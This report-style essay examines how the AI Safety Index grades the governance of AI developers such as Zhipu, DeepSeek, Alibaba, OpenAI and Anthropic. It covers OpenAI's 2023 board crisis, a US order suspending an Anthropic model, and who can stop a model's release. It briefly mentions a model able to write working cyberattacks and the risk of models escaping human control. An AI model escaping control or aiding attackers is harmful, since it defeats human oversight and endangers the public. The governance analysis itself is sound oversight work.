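The governance grades have changed too much to be a steady measure of who holds power. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Zhipu and DeepSeek each a D+ for governance, ahead of Google DeepMind with a D and Meta with a D-. A year later, Google DeepMind had a C- and Meta had a D+, while both Chinese companies had an F.

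Control of these companies changed much less than their grades did. Zhipu's founders remained its largest voting group, and Liang controlled DeepSeek throughout. The indicators and the evidence on whistleblowing did change. It would be odd for a grade for where authority lies to move this far in a year, though a grade for disclosure reasonably could.

xAI's grades reveal a different weakness. It received a C- for governance in Summer 2025, better than Google DeepMind. xAI had given up its benefit-corporation status in May 2024, but the news became public only in August 2025, a month after that edition appeared. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), xAI's governance grade fell to a D. Panellists may have credited xAI in July with a legal commitment that it had abandoned more than a year before. Other evidence changed too, so the lost status cannot account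 for the whole fall with certainty, but the case shows how easily a grader who relies on a company's public description can be wrong about its legal form.

### Can state approval replace internal checks?

Chinese developers already answer to a regulator that can suspend their services. That regulator is more independent of a company's chief executive than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose advice OpenAI's leaders can reject. On this view, a Chinese company has less need for internal committees because the regulator does part of their work.

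The panel's own conclusions partly support this argument. According to the Future of Life Institute, panellists held that the credibility of AI safety "can no longer rest on self-governance" and that companies need outside verification and minimum standards. Axios similarly read the results as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. It seems inconsistent to want more outside control but discount three companies' ratings because those ratings largely reflect regulation.

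Approving a chatbot's content is different from reviewing catastrophic risk. A model could refuse every forbidden question about Chinese politics and still help an attacker break into a power grid. The filing rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

The new export registration could become a real check on the risk of catastrophic cyberattacks, but there is no sign that officials use it to look for models that might escape human control.

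State approval therefore deserves some credit as oversight, especially for consumer products, but it doesn't replace a company's own plan for extreme risks. The panel had good grounds to criticise passivity under Existential Safety. Its case is weaker under Risk Governance, because that indicator includes independent review, which an outside regulator can provide. The institute left the filing system out of its summary of Chinese rules for that indicator.

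### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A fair evaluation of the criteria should include Western companies, whose structures the institute describes in much more detail. By the time reviewers called OpenAI's original structure promising in the first edition of the Index, it had already faced a severe test.

In 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November, four of its six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no vote and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. The board appeared to have the independence from investors that the institute's structure indicator is meant to reward.

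The decision lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them had money at stake, because the dispute endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

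OpenAI's legal structure mattered, because a board that answered to investors would probably not have dismissed Altman against their wishes. But the directors could not make the dismissal last once the staff and the main investor had an alternative to OpenAI. Someone who had read the bylaws would have known that the board could dismiss Altman, but would not have learned from them who had the power to get him reinstated.

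The dispute at OpenAI concerned its chief executive, Sam Altman, rather than a model. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that his dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. If she is right, the board had the power to remove Altman but could not have stopped the ChatGPT launch, because the directors were not told about it in time.

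Graders filling in a grading sheet could easily miss that gap between power and information. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has powers that address the problem on paper, but it would still face the same employees and investors if it used them against the chief executive.

### Anthropic and the US government in 2026

Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model bears more directly on who can stop a release. Mythos could find previously unknown weaknesses in software and write working attacks without human guidance. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave access only to a few trusted organizations, as NDTV reported, because the model could have exposed those weaknesses to criminals.

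Dario Amodei probably made this decision, since Anthropic's policy gives the chief executive the final say. The Long-Term Benefit Trust may have influenced him in advance, or he may have expected its support. But an ordinary company could have made the same choice, as Alibaba did when it withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. Anthropic's restraint is therefore weak evidence that its legal structure affected the decision.

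Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is somewhat better evidence for the structure, because the company clearly gave up business. It refused a demand for unrestricted military use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The institute hopes a public purpose will permit this sort of sacrifice, though a determined chief executive might have refused even without a trust.

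In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with stronger safeguards. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it within days, using export-control powers and citing national security. AFP describes the action as a ban on providing Mythos to foreigners, imposed by 12 June and lifted on 30 June. The Future of Life Institute notes that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

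So officials who owned no part of Anthropic decided whether the company, which had the best governance grade, could keep a model on the market. Neither its public purpose nor its trustees gave it a way to refuse. The institute sent the grading sheets to panellists on 3 June, before the order, so the sheets could not have covered it. But neither of the two governance indicators has an obvious place to record officials' power to make such a decision.

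The case weakens the idea that only Chinese companies are subject to government control. Important differences remain. Anthropic could contest an order in an American court with more hope of success than a Chinese company would have against its own regulators, and it could describe the directive publicly. It could also withdraw the model, which it could not have done if the weights had been open.

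### What do other ratings find?

Ranking Digital Rights, a research organization that scores technology companies on human rights, has examined Alibaba's leadership more closely than the Index has. For its indicator G2, on oversight by senior leaders, it checks whether a company clearly discloses that its board oversees how the company's practices affect freedom of expression and privacy. It then checks for an executive committee, team or officer with the same responsibilities.

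In the 2025 edition, Ranking Digital Rights' *Alibaba Group Holding Limited* gives the company 29 percent for governance, the category that includes G2, and 33 percent overall. Alibaba tied with Baidu for ninth place among 14 digital platforms, ahead of Amazon. The researchers credited Alibaba under G2 with a top-down system for overseeing privacy, but found that its governance measures did not address freedom of expression. They assessed policies in force on 1 August 2024.

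Alibaba had the lowest governance score of all rated companies in Ranking Digital Rights' *Alibaba Group Holding Limited* (2022). Its score had risen 21 points by 2025, which implies an earlier score of about 8 percent. New evidence included a commitment to human rights, a board-level system for compliance and risk, and a confidential channel for employees to report privacy concerns.

The Future of Life Institute scored Alibaba's whistleblowing policy using a code from 2014, although another group of researchers had found newer arrangements, including that channel, in documents in force almost two years before the Index's deadline. A privacy channel would not necessarily cover reports about a dangerous model, so it might have added little to Alibaba's score of 0.5. Still, the institute's information about Alibaba was out of date, and a check against other ratings could have revealed this.

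*Why Chinese tech giants are racing to improve transparency* (Zhang, 2025) attributes the improvement by Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to outside pressure. Regulatory crackdowns in China and the threat of delisting in the United States had driven away foreign investors, who wanted better information about how the companies were run. Alibaba and Baidu also gave feedback on their evaluations for the first time. The explanation is plausible, but Zhang compares only a few companies, and many things changed at once.

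If she is right, investors can persuade Chinese companies to publish more about their governance, even when safety campaigners cannot. Listing should then make Zhipu more transparent, and DeepSeek would probably disclose more if it listed. But companies that disclose more might not behave better. The rating organization points out that South Korea fined AliExpress, Alibaba's international shopping site, for mishandling users' information despite the group's privacy commitments.

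Ranking Digital Rights also came closer than the Index to identifying who controls Alibaba. It grades the listed parent and notes that company insiders nominate candidates for the board. It slightly overstates the insiders' power, since they can nominate only a simple majority of the directors. But readers still learn that shareholders do not control the board, even though each share carries one vote.

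This rating cannot show who decides whether to release a Qwen model. The services it covers are the shopping site Taobao and the voice assistant AliGenie, and its questions concern human rights rather than catastrophic AI risk. It does not cover Zhipu or DeepSeek.

SaferAI's ratings are closer in subject but provide no second opinion on these three companies, because they cover only published safety frameworks.

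### Four questions about each company

A more direct way to find authority is to ask who could stop a release, who could remove that person, whom the company must tell about a dangerous model, and which public documents show the answers. The table is this report's own analysis, not part of the Index. It leaves out officials' general powers, which are similar for all three companies, and marks what is unknown.

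| Question | Zhipu | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release? | Probably Zhang Peng, the chief executive; the board could overrule him. Unknown: whether the Safety Center can delay a release | Liang Wenfeng. Unknown: whether anyone else can without his agreement | Probably Eddie Wu, the chief executive; the board could intervene. Unknown: whether either safety team can delay a release |
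| Who can remove that person? | The board; the founders' votes strongly influence who sits on it | Nobody else inside the company, as far as is known | The board; the Alibaba Partnership can appoint a majority of it |
| Who must be told about a dangerous model? | The authorities, under a policy Zhipu says it has. Unknown: whether the board must also know | Unknown beyond the legal filing and registration duties | Unknown beyond those duties; the board's risk committee could receive a warning, but no known rule requires one |
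| What public document shows it? | Filings show the board and the founders' votes, and survey answers describe the reporting policy. None names who approves a release | Register data show Liang's control. No known document sets out a release process | The annual report shows the board, and reports of company announcements show Wu's role. None names who approves a release |

Ethics committees might belong in the first row too, but their practical power at the three companies is unknown.

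All three companies share the label "For-profit company", but they differ in who makes decisions and who can check them. DeepSeek has the clearest decision-maker and the weakest known check on him. If the chief executive wanted to release a model despite its dangers, there would be directors to appeal to at Zhipu and Alibaba, but none are known at DeepSeek.

Zhipu and Alibaba may still be unsafe, because their directors might never hear of the danger or might want the revenue as much as the chief executive does. A panellist reading the same table could reasonably fail all three companies, because no document shows that a safety objection would reach someone able and willing to act on it.

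Anthropic is a useful comparison because a reader can answer most of the questions from its published policies. That justifies a higher grade for transparency but does not show that the directors or trustees could stop Amodei in time.
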